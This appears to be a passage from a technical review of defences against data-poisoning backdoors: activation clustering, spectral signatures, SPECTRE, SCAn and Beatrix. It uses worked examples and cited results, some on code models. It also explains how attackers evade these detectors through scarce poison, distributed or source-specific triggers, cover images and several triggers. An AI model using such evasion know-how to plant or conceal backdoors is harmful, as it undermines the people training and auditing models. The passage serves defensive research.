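Reclassification takes a lot of computation because it requires training two new networks for each class, according to *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020). That makes 20 for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for a dataset with a thousand classes. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox avoids much of this training by rechecking only clusters that a faster rule has already flagged, but it therefore never rechecks poison that the faster rule misses.

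Rules can also be combined. By default, TrojanVision applies the size limit only to classes with a silhouette above 0.1, so it would have missed the poisoned warning signs. Zhong and colleagues looked for a high silhouette and a cluster about as large as they expected the poisoned set to be. They knew how many images they had poisoned, which a real defender wouldn't know.

A person can check a flagged cluster by looking at its contents. Chen and colleagues made a mosaic of the images in each cluster, and the poisoned cluster in the speed-limit class visibly consisted of stop signs with Post-its on them. For the film reviews, they used a program to list each cluster's main topics. The poisoned cluster's list included the signature as well as "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews. Inspection should also work when the trigger is invisible, though probably not against a clean-label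 attack.

### Repairing the model

After finding the poisoned samples, the defender's obvious repair is to delete them and train a new network from scratch. Chen and colleagues also tried a faster repair, in which they relabeled the poisoned samples with their source class and continued training the existing network on them. The network then learns to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign.

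They tested this repair on an MNIST network trained with 33% poison. On a mixture of clean and triggered test images, the network's error rate for each digit was between 31% and 35% before the repair and at most 1.6% after it. The repair took 14 passes over the relabelled samples alone, whereas training from scratch took 80 passes over the whole dataset.

To relabel the poisoned samples, the defender needs to know their source class, which exclusionary reclassification supplies. If the poison came from several classes, a single new label would be wrong for many of the samples, and the defender would have to relabel them individually. Any clean samples in the flagged cluster would also get wrong labels. For both reasons, it is worth testing the repaired network on relabelled samples held back from the repair. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox does this, and by default stops training once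 the backdoor works on at most 1% of them or after 50 passes.

### Too little poison, and too much

A small example shows why the amount of poison matters. Suppose the speed-limit class has 5,000 clean images, half taken by day and half at night, and the network responds slightly differently to the two. In a simplified feature space, all the daytime images lie at (−1, 0), all the night-time images at (1, 0), and all the poisoned images at (0, 6). The poisoned images are six units from the centre of the clean images, while the clean images are only one unit from it.

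2-means could put the poison in a cluster of its own. The clean images would share a centre at (0, 0), each at a squared distance of 1, so the total would be 5,000. It could also separate day from night and add the poison to one of the halves. When n samples at one point share a cluster with m samples at another, and the squared distance between the points is d², their squared distances from the common centre add up to

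nm/(n + m) · d²

The squared distance between the poison and either half is 1² + 6² = 37. With 250 poisoned images and 2,500 clean ones in the mixed cluster, the total is 250·2,500/2,750 · 37, or about 8,409. With 15 poisoned images it is about 552.

| Split | Total with 250 poisoned | Total with 15 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Poison against clean | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Day against night, with the poison in one half | 8,409 | 552 |

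With 250 poisoned images, separating them from the clean images gives the lower total. The smaller cluster then contains 250 of the 5,250 images, or 4.8%, and the size rule correctly flags it.

With 15 poisoned images, dividing the class into day and night is a far better split than separating poisoned images from clean ones. The clusters contain 2,500 and 2,515 images, which is almost even, so the class passes the size rule as clean. The poisoned images haven't moved in feature space, but there are too few of them to affect the clustering. In this example, it would take 143 poisoned images for them to get their own cluster.

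The other rules don't help here. The silhouette score measures how distinct the daytime images are from the night-time ones. If the defender removes the poisoned cluster and retrains, the new network will give most of its 2,515 images the label they already have, because 2,500 of them are clean. If the class had 3,500 daytime and 1,500 night-time images, the size rule could do more harm than missing the poison, because the smaller cluster would make up about 30% of the class and the defender would delete about 1,500 good images.

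Researchers have seen both failures in practice. In a test on code models, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) reports that only 0.3% of the examples in the smaller cluster were poisoned. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) poisoned 0.1% of the harmless programs used to train a malware detector, and found that poisoned models did not necessarily have higher silhouette scores than clean ones. The low poisoning rate may not be the only reason, because the attack may also have made the poisoned and clean programs more alike in feature space.

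The size rule also fails when too much of the target class is poisoned. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 35%, using a small white square as the trigger. When 5% of the whole training set was poisoned, poison made up 33% of the target class, just under the limit, and the rule caught 96.0% of the poisoned images. At 10%, poison made up half of the target class. The rule then flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of five training runs, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered test images.

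On the X-rays, the same 10% made up only 28% of the target class, which was larger to begin with. The size rule caught at least 466 of the 471 poisoned images in every run and flagged no clean ones. Tamang didn't check whether 2-means had separated the poison in the CIFAR-10 class that was half poisoned. Even if it had, each cluster would have contained about half of the class, so the size rule would have flagged neither.

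### False alarms on clean classes

Chen and colleagues' silhouette threshold comes from small networks on fairly simple data. Their clean MNIST classes never scored above 0.11. Xiang and colleagues trained clean networks of four types on CIFAR-10, and the highest class score for each type ranged from 0.23 to 0.52. The type with the highest scores was a wide version of ResNet. All six clean networks they trained of this type had at least one class scoring 0.35 or more, so a threshold of 0.15 would have raised a false alarm on every one. When they raised the threshold to 0.52 to prevent this, the rule missed more than half of the 18 attacks they tried on that type.

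They also tested how well 2-means clustering separates poisoned images from clean ones when the defender already knows the target class. The triggers were faint patterns or changes to a few pixels, and about a tenth of the target class was poisoned, similar to the lowest rate in Chen and colleagues' tests. On the wide network, clustering caught at least 78% of the poisoned images in every attack and usually flagged almost no clean ones. On a version with fewer filters per layer, it flagged at least 20% of the clean images in 16 of the 18 attacks. In the worst case, it flagged 45% of the clean images and only 30.6% of the poisoned ones. After they removed the flagged images and retrained the network, the backdoor still worked 99.3% of the time.

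Xiang and colleagues found that the narrower network often placed the poison close to the clean images of the target class, so 2-means split the class along its natural divisions. The same happens in the day-and-night example if the poison is two units from the centre instead of six. Even with 500 poisoned images, separating day from night gives a total of about 2,083, compared with 5,000 for separating the poison. Guo and colleagues similarly report in their survey that 2-means can perfectly separate poison with a visible trigger on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but does worse when the trigger is subtle.

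Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found high silhouettes in clean ImageNet classes too. They searched ordinary networks for patterns that worked as triggers although nobody had planted them. They compared sets of clean images with sets that also included images carrying those patterns, and many of the clean sets had the higher silhouette. The networks had never trained on these triggers, so the test provides little evidence about how well activation clustering finds planted backdoors. But a defender using a fixed threshold would still have flagged many of the clean sets.

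False alarms can depend on chance in training. Tamang trained five networks on the same clean CIFAR-10 data, changing only the random seed. The size rule flagged nothing in three of them, but it flagged 1,731 images in one and 1,499 in another. Tamang has no explanation. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so each count could be the smaller cluster of a single class, just under the 35% limit in one run and at 30% in the other. A defender could repeat the training with several seeds and discount any flagged cluster that appears only once.

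Another remedy is to choose the number of clusters from the data. Cluster impurity, a defence that Xiang and colleagues compared with activation clustering, fits a Gaussian mixture to each class and uses a statistical criterion to set the number of clusters. A class that naturally has two groups can then have a third cluster for the poison. To find the poisoned clusters, the defender blurs the images in each one and checks whether the network's labels change, since blurring tends to destroy a faint trigger. In one attack on the narrower network, this method caught 96.5% of the poison and flagged no clean images, while 2-means caught 23.0% of the poison and flagged 41.7% of the clean images.

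On the wide network, however, the criterion always chose a single cluster, so the method found nothing in any of the 18 attacks. The layer used has 512 activations, so describing the shape of one cluster takes more than 131,000 numbers, and the target class had only about 5,500 images from which to estimate them.

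## Finding poisoned training samples by spectral signatures

Activation clustering misses the poison when a class splits more naturally in some way other than into clean and poisoned samples, and the defender still needs a rule for deciding which clusters to remove. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed a detector that does not use clustering. It scores every training sample by its distance from the class average in one particular direction of feature space, and the defender deletes the samples with the highest scores. The spectral signature is the trace the poison leaves in this direction.

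The method assumes an attacker who supplies only data, though one who may know the network's design and the training procedure.

### Scoring samples along one direction

The samples with a given label have an average representation r̄. A unit vector u specifies a direction in feature space. For a sample with representation r, (r − r̄)·u is its signed distance from the average along u. The average of the squared distances over these samples is the variance along u. The variance depends on the direction, and the covariance matrix Σ gives it for any u as uᵀΣu.

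The defender wants the direction with the most variance. To find it, a program subtracts r̄ from each representation, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix M, and applies singular value decomposition to M. This returns directions, called singular vectors, each with a singular value that measures the spread of the data along it. If the singular value is s and the class has n samples, the variance in that direction is s²/n. The defender therefore uses the top singular vector, v, which has the largest singular value.

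The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record every sample's representation and subtract the class average.
3. Compute the top singular vector v of these centred representations.
4. Give each sample the score τ = ((r − r̄)·v)².
5. Choose an upper bound ε on the poisoned share of a class, and remove the samples with the highest scores, up to a share of 1.5ε.
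6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining samples.

In the day-and-night example from activation clustering, the class has 2,500 daytime images at (−1, 0), 2,500 night-time images at (1, 0) and 250 poisoned images at (0, 6). The average is at (0, 0.29). The variance is 0.95 in the horizontal direction, which separates day from night, and 1.63 in the vertical direction, which separates poisoned images from clean ones. So v points vertically. Each clean image scores 0.29², or about 0.08, and each poisoned image scores 5.71², or about 32.7, so the defender deletes the poisoned images first.

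With only 15 poisoned images, the vertical variance falls to 0.11 and v points horizontally. Every clean image then scores about 1 and every poisoned image scores 0, so the defender deletes clean images and keeps all the poisoned ones. v turns vertical, toward the poison, once there are 143 poisoned images, the same number that 2-means needed in this example. Both methods rely on the largest source of variation in a class, so they fail when the poison isn't that source.

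### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which v separates clean and poisoned samples. Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned. Let μ_D be the average of the clean representations, μ_W the average of the poisoned ones, and Δ = μ_D − μ_W. The average of the whole class lies on the line between μ_D and μ_W, ε‖Δ‖ from μ_D and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from μ_W.

These offsets add variance along the line. The clean samples contribute (1 − ε)·ε²·ΔΔᵀ to the covariance and the poisoned ones ε·(1 − ε)²·ΔΔᵀ, which together make ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ. The covariance of the mixed class is therefore

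Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

where Σ_D and Σ_W are the covariances within the two groups. The matrix ΔΔᵀ adds a variance of ‖Δ‖² in the direction of Δ and nothing at right angles to it.

Now assume that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Since v has the most variance of all directions, it has at least as much as the direction of Δ, and so

σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v·Δ)² ≥ ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

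If ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε and ε is below one half, rearranging this gives (v·Δ)² ≥ ⅔‖Δ‖², which is at least 4σ²/ε. So v is aligned closely enough with Δ that the two averages lie at least 2σ/√ε apart along v.

The last step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for data with any distribution. At most a fraction σ²/s² of a group can lie further than s from the group's average. Setting s = σ/√ε makes that fraction ε. The two averages are at least 2s apart, so a threshold between them leaves at most about ε of each group on the wrong side. Squaring the projection loses a little precision, because clean samples far out in the direction opposite the poison also get high scores, but this matters little when ε is small.

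Suppose ε = 0.1, σ² = 1 and ‖Δ‖² = 60, which just meets the condition. If both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction, the combined variance is 1 + 0.1·0.9·60 = 6.4 along the poison direction and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. The clean average lies 0.1·√60 from the class average, so it scores 0.1²·60 = 0.6. The poisoned average scores 0.9²·60 = 48.6.

The condition gets harder to meet as the poison gets scarcer:

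| Poisoned share of the class | Required ‖Δ‖² | Required ‖Δ‖ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60σ² | 7.7σ |
| 5% | 120σ² | 11.0σ |
| 1% | 600σ² | 24.5σ |
| 0.3% | 2,000σ² | 44.7σ |

These are shares of the target class. A share of 3% requires a ‖Δ‖² of about 200σ², and that share was enough for Tajalli and colleagues to plant a fully reliable backdoor in CIFAR-10.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because Tran and colleagues' definition of separation allows errors of up to ε in each group. They write that removing the top ε share is essentially certain to remove all the poison, but in a class of 900 clean and 100 poisoned samples, nearly 90 clean samples could score above the threshold. If those also scored higher than every poisoned sample, removing the top 150 samples would leave about 40 poisoned ones behind. Results on real data are rarely this bad, because Chebyshev's inequality allows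 for the worst possible distribution.

A second version of the result covers finite datasets. It requires ‖Δ‖² ≥ 10σ²/ε and a number of samples that grows with d·log n/ε, where d is the number of activations in a representation. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) repeated the method on a similar network, with 4,096 activations per image and 5,000 clean images per class. At ε = 5%, d/ε alone is about 82,000, so the theorem probably doesn't apply to datasets of this size. It is more useful as an explanation of when the method should work than as a guarantee.

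### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images, which they call 5% and 10%, to a class with 5,000 clean ones. The trigger was a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, and all the poisoned images in an attack came from one source class. They took the representations from the second-to-last block of a ResNet. Using that block removed the most poison on average, though many of the later layers also worked.

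The table shows some of the attacks. The last column is the share of the same triggered images that a network trained on clean data misclassified as the target class.

| Target class | Poisoned images added | ASR before | Poisoned images left | ASR after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
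| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 250 | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

In tests on 18 attacks with 250 poisoned images, the spectral signature method removed every poisoned image in nine attacks and left at most one in another four. In the worst case, 57 poisoned images remained, too few to preserve the backdoor. Accuracy on clean images stayed between about 92% and 93% in all 18 attacks.

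The method did best against the strongest backdoors. When the attack succeeded on more than 95% of triggered images, the method missed at most one of the 250 poisoned images, and it missed the most in the two weakest attacks. This fits Tran and colleagues' explanation of the signature. A trigger that reliably predicts the label is useful to the network, so training amplifies the network's response to it from layer to layer, which moves the poisoned samples away from the clean ones. A network that has only partly learned the trigger amplifies this response less, so the poisoned samples stay closer to the clean ones.

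The same test failed on raw pixels, even when the researchers turned off data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts training images and would have moved the trigger around. Photographs of birds differ so much in their pixels that a small mark adds almost nothing to the variance. Two simpler scores, the length of the representation vector and its projection on a random direction, also left a good deal of overlap between clean and poisoned images.

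Adding poisoned images to a class raised its largest singular values. For the clean birds, the top three were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. After the researchers added poisoned planes, they were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The new second and third values are close to the old first and second, as would happen if the poison had added a new direction with the largest singular value and the others had moved down one place. The same pattern appeared when the researchers added poisoned cars to the cats, where the values went from 1,017, 892 and 878 to 1,884, 1,031 and 914.

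These figures also allow a rough check of the theory. The planes moved the class average by 6.19. If there were 500 of them, the number this attack needed to work, they made up one eleventh of the class, so ‖Δ‖ was about 11·6.19 = 68 and ‖Δ‖² about 4,600. The clean birds had a variance of 1,194²/5,000, or about 285, in their top direction. The condition therefore requires ‖Δ‖² to be at least 6·285·11, or about 18,800, which is four times what the attack produced. Yet the method left at most seven poisoned images behind in every attack that used 500 of them on this type of network. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, so the method can still work when the gap is too small to meet it.

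### A class made of two kinds of animal

Poisoned samples should be harder to find in a varied class, because the clean samples might differ more from one another than from the poisoned ones. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class. They then labelled poisoned cars as pets in some attacks and poisoned pets as cars in others.

With pets as the target, the method removed all the poison in all eight attacks, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from at least 89.8% to at most 0.3%. With cars as the target, it left zero to six poisoned images, and the ASR after retraining was at most 0.25%.

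The test was probably easier than it looks. Training did not require the network to tell cats and dogs apart, as with the digits that Chen and colleagues merged, so their representations may not have differed much. Cats and dogs are also fairly alike. Chen and colleagues' class of warning signs would be a harder test.

### Less poison and other triggers

The method did less well in later tests. Hayase and colleagues reran it on CIFAR-10 as a baseline for their own detector, which first rescales the clean data so that no ordinary direction dominates. They gave the method the target class and the exact number of poisoned images. The poisoned images were trucks labelled as deer, with either a single changed pixel or a pattern of faint stripes as the trigger.

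| Trigger | Poisoned images | ASR before | Poisoned images removed | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% |
| Pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% |
| Pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% |
| Stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 97.6% |
| Stripes | 250 | 96.1% | 2 | 96.8% |

With 125 pixel-triggered images, the defender deleted 187 images of real deer and none of the poison, as in the example with 15 poisoned images. The backdoor then worked better. Much of the improvement may be chance variation between training runs, because deleting so few clean images hardly changes the poison's share of the class.

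Hayase and colleagues attribute the failures to how the clean data varies. Representations vary far more in some directions than in others, and the direction that separates poisoned images from clean ones is often one in which clean images vary little. A modest amount of poison can stand out clearly in that direction without making it the direction of largest variance. The defender then scores the images by some ordinary difference between clean images of deer.

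The method can fail abruptly when there are fewer poisoned images. In a clean-label attack, it removed all the poisoned images when there were 250, but only one when there were 125. The smaller attack still had a success rate of 84.3%.

It isn't clear why the method did so much worse with 250 pixel-triggered images than in the original tests, where it never left more than 57. The choice of classes may be part of the reason, since results varied widely when Hayase and colleagues tried nine other pairs of source and target class with 500 pixel-triggered images. The method removed between 195 and 491 of the images, and the ASR fell below 5% for only three pairs. With cars as the target, it removed 283 images, but the ASR rose from 95.1% to 99.4%.

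Tran and colleagues tested only small marks, but distributed triggers such as stripes can be harder to detect than a pixel, even though a feature-space detector doesn't depend on where in the image a trigger is. The stripes evaded the method even with 500 poisoned images and an almost perfectly reliable backdoor, so a strong backdoor doesn't always leave a strong signature.

Large amounts of poison can also defeat the method. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) measured how often a network labelled triggered CIFAR-10 images correctly before and after each defence. A network without a backdoor would score roughly 86%, about the same as on clean images. In two attacks that mislabelled 5% of the whole training set, spectral signatures raised the figure only from 12.9% to 13.6% and from 10.7% to 13.3%. The method may have failed because the poison came from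 many source classes, which would make it more varied than poison from one. With 1.5% of the whole set poisoned, it raised one network's figure from 19.9% to 31.0% and another's from 49.6% to 78.2%.

Spectral signatures did better on clean-label attacks, in one case raising accuracy on triggered images from 41.9% to 85.6%. Activation clustering reached 51.1% against the same attack, and spectral signatures beat it in all eight of the attacks that Khaddaj and colleagues tried. They used their own implementation of spectral signatures, so the exact figures may differ from those of the original code.

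### Choosing how much to remove

The defender must set the bound ε before seeing any scores. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, argue that a real defender is unlikely to know the poisoning rate. They tune both the share of samples to remove and the number of singular vectors to use. In their tests on models of program code, at least one alternative outperformed the usual settings in two thirds of the attack scenarios.

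If the defender sets the bound too low, poisoned images can stay in the training set. Suppose an attacker has added 250 images to a class and the defender expects at most 100. The defender removes 150 images, so at least 100 poisoned ones remain. That could easily be enough for the backdoor to work, since 125 images gave an ASR of 62.7% in Hayase and colleagues' tests.

A bound that is too high removes more clean data than necessary. The defender doesn't know which class is the target, so the procedure removes the same number of samples from every class, 1.5 times the bound. With a bound of 500 images, it removes 750 from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or 7,500 in all. If only 250 images are poisoned, at least 7,250 of the removed images are clean. Even when the bound is exactly right, the factor of 1.5 means that some clean images are lost.

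The lost samples can also come disproportionately from one subgroup. Suppose a clean class has 3,500 daytime images with features at (−1, 0) and 1,500 night-time images with features at (1, 0). The average is (−0.4, 0), so each daytime image scores 0.36 and each night-time image scores 1.96. If a defender removes the 375 highest-scoring images, all of them are night-time images, a quarter of that group. Overall accuracy might barely change, and a test set with few night-time images wouldn't reveal the damage.

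*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) reports a similar problem with code-completion models. Many of the samples with the highest scores were clean, and removing them before retraining can make the model worse.

Software defaults don't solve this. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses an expected poison share of 0.33 and a multiplier of 1.5 unless the user changes them. Multiplied together, as in the original rule, these values would flag almost half of every class.

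*SCRUB-FL* instead flags samples whose scores lie more than κ standard deviations above the class average, so the number flagged can vary from class to class. The defender must choose κ rather than ε, and many clean classes will still have a few samples above any reasonable threshold. As written, the rule also does not square the projections and flags only large positive values. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so a program that follows the formula literally could miss poisoned samples with large negative projections.

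Spectral signatures rank samples but don't show whether the dataset is poisoned, whatever the cut-off. The original procedure deletes the same share of samples from a clean class as from a poisoned one. To find out whether the dataset is poisoned, a defender has to inspect the flagged samples, or retrain without them and look for a change in behaviour that they would explain.

### Whether signatures are a barrier to attackers

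Tran and colleagues describe spectral signatures as a property of all known backdoor attacks and as "a certain barrier" to designing new ones. They argue that an attacker who wanted to avoid detection would have to rule out such signatures or show that training never creates them. Their reason is that training amplifies any feature that predicts the label well. The attacks of 2018 did leave signatures when there was enough poisoned data, so their claim was reasonable as a summary of what they had tested.

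But the proof shows only that a large enough gap makes poison detectable, not that a working backdoor must produce one. To give a triggered image the target label, the network only has to move the image's representation across the boundary between two classes. The training loss doesn't require the representation to land far from the clean samples on the other side. Even with a large gap, poison can go undetected if the attacker uses little of it, as the 6σ²/ε condition suggests.

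Attacks that left no usable signature appeared within about a year. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The defender knew the target class and flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of the 135 was poisoned. The paper attributes this to the small difference between poisoned and clean images in feature space.

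Mądry later co-wrote *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* with Khaddaj and others, and it takes a more cautious view. The paper lists spectral signatures among the defences that assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples form separate groups in feature space, and notes that an attacker who knows about the defence can violate this assumption. It also argues that a trigger can be indistinguishable from a natural feature. To illustrate this, the researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing any labels. The trained network then tended to label other images with hats as cats.

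The gap an attack leaves between poisoned and clean samples should therefore be measured for each attack. Tajalli and colleagues measured it for ten attacks. Patches and blended overlays left large gaps in feature space, while attacks designed to avoid separation left small ones, though some of these attacks worked unreliably.

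## Detectors for small amounts of poison and class-specific triggers

Spectral signatures miss the poison when some ordinary difference between clean images causes more variation than the poison does. In the earlier example with 10% poison, the class had a variance of 6.4 along the poison direction, compared with 1 among the clean images. Suppose all the images, poisoned or not, also have a variance of 10 in a second direction because some signs are in sunlight and others in shade. The top singular vector then points mostly along this lighting direction instead of the poison direction.

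A defender who knew how much clean images vary in each direction could correct for this. Dividing by the clean variance turns the 10 into 10/10 = 1 and leaves the poison direction at 6.4/1 = 6.4, so the poison direction is on top again. Statisticians call this rescaling whitening. It replaces each representation r with

r̃ = Σ_D^(−1/2) (r − μ_D)

where μ_D and Σ_D are the mean and covariance of the clean images. The difficulty is that the defender doesn't know which images are clean. Whitening with the variance of the whole class gives 10/10 and 6.4/6.4, which are both 1, so no direction stands out.

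Detecting small amounts of poison is worth the effort because attackers can succeed with so little. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified statistical model. An attacker who uses a sixteenth of the poison needs a trigger four times as strong if the model cannot learn new features, but only twice as strong if it can.

### SPECTRE: estimating the clean images' variation

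SPECTRE, the detector that Hayase and colleagues proposed in 2021, estimates the clean mean and covariance in a way that a minority of poisoned images can't distort much. For each class it works as follows:

1. Reduce the representations from 4,096 numbers to a much smaller number, k. A reliable covariance estimate needs a number of samples that grows with the square of the dimension, and a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 clean images.
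2. Compute the covariance of all the images. Look for a quadratic function of the representations that varies far more than it would if the data followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Discard the images with extreme values of that function, and repeat until no such function remains.
3. Estimate the mean in a similar way, and whiten all the images with the two estimates.
4. Score each image, and remove the highest-scoring ones, up to 1.5 times the expected amount of poison.

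The score is a compromise between two simpler ones. An image's total distance from the centre includes many directions that have nothing to do with the poison, while its distance along the top direction misses poison that is spread over several. SPECTRE uses every direction but gives more weight to those with more variance left after whitening. A direction with variance s gets the weight

exp(4(s − 1)/(s_max − 1))

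where s_max is the largest variance. If three directions have variances of 6.4, 3.7 and 1, their weights are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1. In one test with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the top direction alone missed 118 of them, and the weighted score missed none.

No single k worked for every attack, so SPECTRE tries many values and keeps the one with the highest average score. It chooses the target class the same way, and chose correctly for every attack with an ASR above 33%.

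The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for trucks labelled as deer. The smallest attack used 62 images, or about 1.2% of the target class.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | ASR before | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by clustering | Removed by SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 375 | 500 | 0.0% |
| Pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 11 | 122 | 0.0% |
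| Pixel | 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 2 | 59 | 0.0% |
| Stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 151 | 493 | 0.4% |
| Stripes | 125 | 91.2% | 0 | 16 | 123 | 0.0% |
| Stripes | 62 | 74.4% | 0 | 4 | 62 | 0.1% |

The comparison with clustering is a little unfair. The researchers used their knowledge of which cluster held more poison, but deleted only a random sample from that cluster, matching the number of images the other methods deleted. If 2-means had split the class in half and put all 125 poisoned images on one side, a sample of 187 would contain about nine of them, close to the 11 in the table. Deleting the whole cluster would have removed more poison, but also half the class.

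When only 15 images were poisoned, SPECTRE found none of them, but the pixel and stripe backdoors then worked on less than 1% of images. Much of SPECTRE's success comes from its robust estimate of the covariance. With 250 striped images, whitening with the class's ordinary covariance removed 105 of them, while whitening with the robust estimate removed 248.

SPECTRE is less dependable when the attacker uses several triggers. Hayase and colleagues divided the poisoned images into three groups, gave each group a different pixel, and used all three pixels at test time. This made little difference with trucks and deer. But when they labelled 125 dogs as cats, SPECTRE removed only one poisoned image, and the ASR rose from 53.3% to 66.8% after retraining. It found none of 125 frogs labelled as birds. They suspect that in these cases the network had already merged the poisoned and clean images in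 an earlier layer, which whitening a later layer can't undo. Against a single pixel, SPECTRE removed at least 118 of 125 images for all nine other class pairs they tried.

SPECTRE needs no clean images, but the defender must have the training set and guess the poisoning rate. It takes a lot of computation because it repeats the robust estimate for many values of k in every class. A direct implementation takes time proportional to the fourth power of k, but the researchers reduced this to the square of k. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proves that, in a simplified setting, a training scheme that filters its data with SPECTRE prevents the network from learning the backdoor.

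### Triggers that work on only one class

A backdoored network normally responds to the trigger regardless of the picture underneath, so a sticker on a yield sign activates the same backdoor as a sticker on a stop sign. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) measured this on German traffic signs. Although all the poisoned images came from one class, the network gave the target label to 54.6% of triggered images from all classes and to 98.7% of random images that had the trigger but showed no traffic sign.

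An attacker can prevent this by adding cover images, which contain the trigger but come from other classes and keep their correct labels. The network must then learn that a sticker means "speed limit" only on a stop sign. In one test, such a source-specific trigger worked on 98.0% of images from the source class and 4.7% of images from other classes. Because the network must use the features of both the stop sign and the sticker, the trigger no longer dominates the representations of poisoned images. In a two-dimensional plot, they overlapped with those of clean images.

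This makes most of the detectors described so far less reliable. When Tang and colleagues set activation clustering to catch 95% of target classes, it flagged no clean classes with an ordinary trigger but 77.5% of them with a source-specific one. SentiNet's false positive rate on images rose from 0.08% to 82.6%, even though the researchers had given it the trigger's exact location. A sticker that works only on stop signs has little effect when pasted onto other signs.

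However, the overlap depends partly on how the defender trains the network. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that source-specific poison in CIFAR-10 still formed a visibly separate group when they trained with standard data augmentation.

### SCAn: one group or two

Tang and colleagues designed SCAn to find source-specific poison by comparing each class with the others. They assume that a representation is the sum of two parts:

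r = μ_t + e

The class part, μ_t, is the same for every image of class t. The variation part, e, covers factors such as pose and lighting, and follows the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, μ_t would describe whose face it is, and e would describe the smile or the angle of the head. Since people smile in much the same way, a defender can learn the distribution of e from a few clean images of many people.

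The defender first estimates the covariance S of the variation part from clean images. For each class, SCAn then fits the suspect images in two ways: as one group around a single centre, and as two groups around different centres, μ₁ and μ₂, with both groups varying according to S. To find the two groups, SCAn divides the images at random, then repeatedly computes the centres and reassigns each image to the group that fits it better.

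A likelihood-ratio test measures how much better two groups fit than one. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, showed that its statistic is roughly

J = (n₁n₂/N) · (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups and N is their sum. The S⁻¹ has the same effect as whitening. Suppose a class has 900 clean and 100 poisoned images, with a squared distance of 60 between their centres. If the clean variance in that direction is 1, J is 90·60 = 5,400. If the groups are just as far apart in the lighting direction, where the clean variance is 10, J is only 540, because clean images often differ that much. J also falls when there is less poison. With 990 clean and 10 poisoned images it is 594 in the poison direction.

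SCAn flags a class if its J is abnormally far from the median J of all classes. It detected source-specific triggers at the same 95% rate while flagging 0.15% of clean traffic-sign classes and no clean CIFAR-10 classes.

The clean images made up 10% of the dataset in the main tests, but 0.3% was enough to identify the target class. SCAn also still worked when up to 17% of these supposedly clean images were poisoned. With 1% clean data, it began to miss target classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each for a different class. With 18% clean data, it could handle 21 target classes out of 43. If more than half the classes are targets, the comparison fails because the median belongs to a poisoned class, though such attacks also damage the model. On ImageNet, targeting that many classes reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and the ASR from 99.3% to 58.4%.

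SCAn can also check inputs to a deployed model, but it needs about 50 triggered images before it becomes reliable. An attacker could get past an authentication system many times before then. SCAn is also slow because it refits the class for every new input. Ma and colleagues measured 13.58 seconds per image.

### Beatrix: how filters respond together

SCAn needs the features of poisoned and clean images to have different centres. Per-image triggers can make this difference very small because the pattern changes from image to image. Ma and colleagues also question the assumption, made by both SCAn and SPECTRE, that the data are Gaussian. In their test, about 60% of features were not Gaussian.

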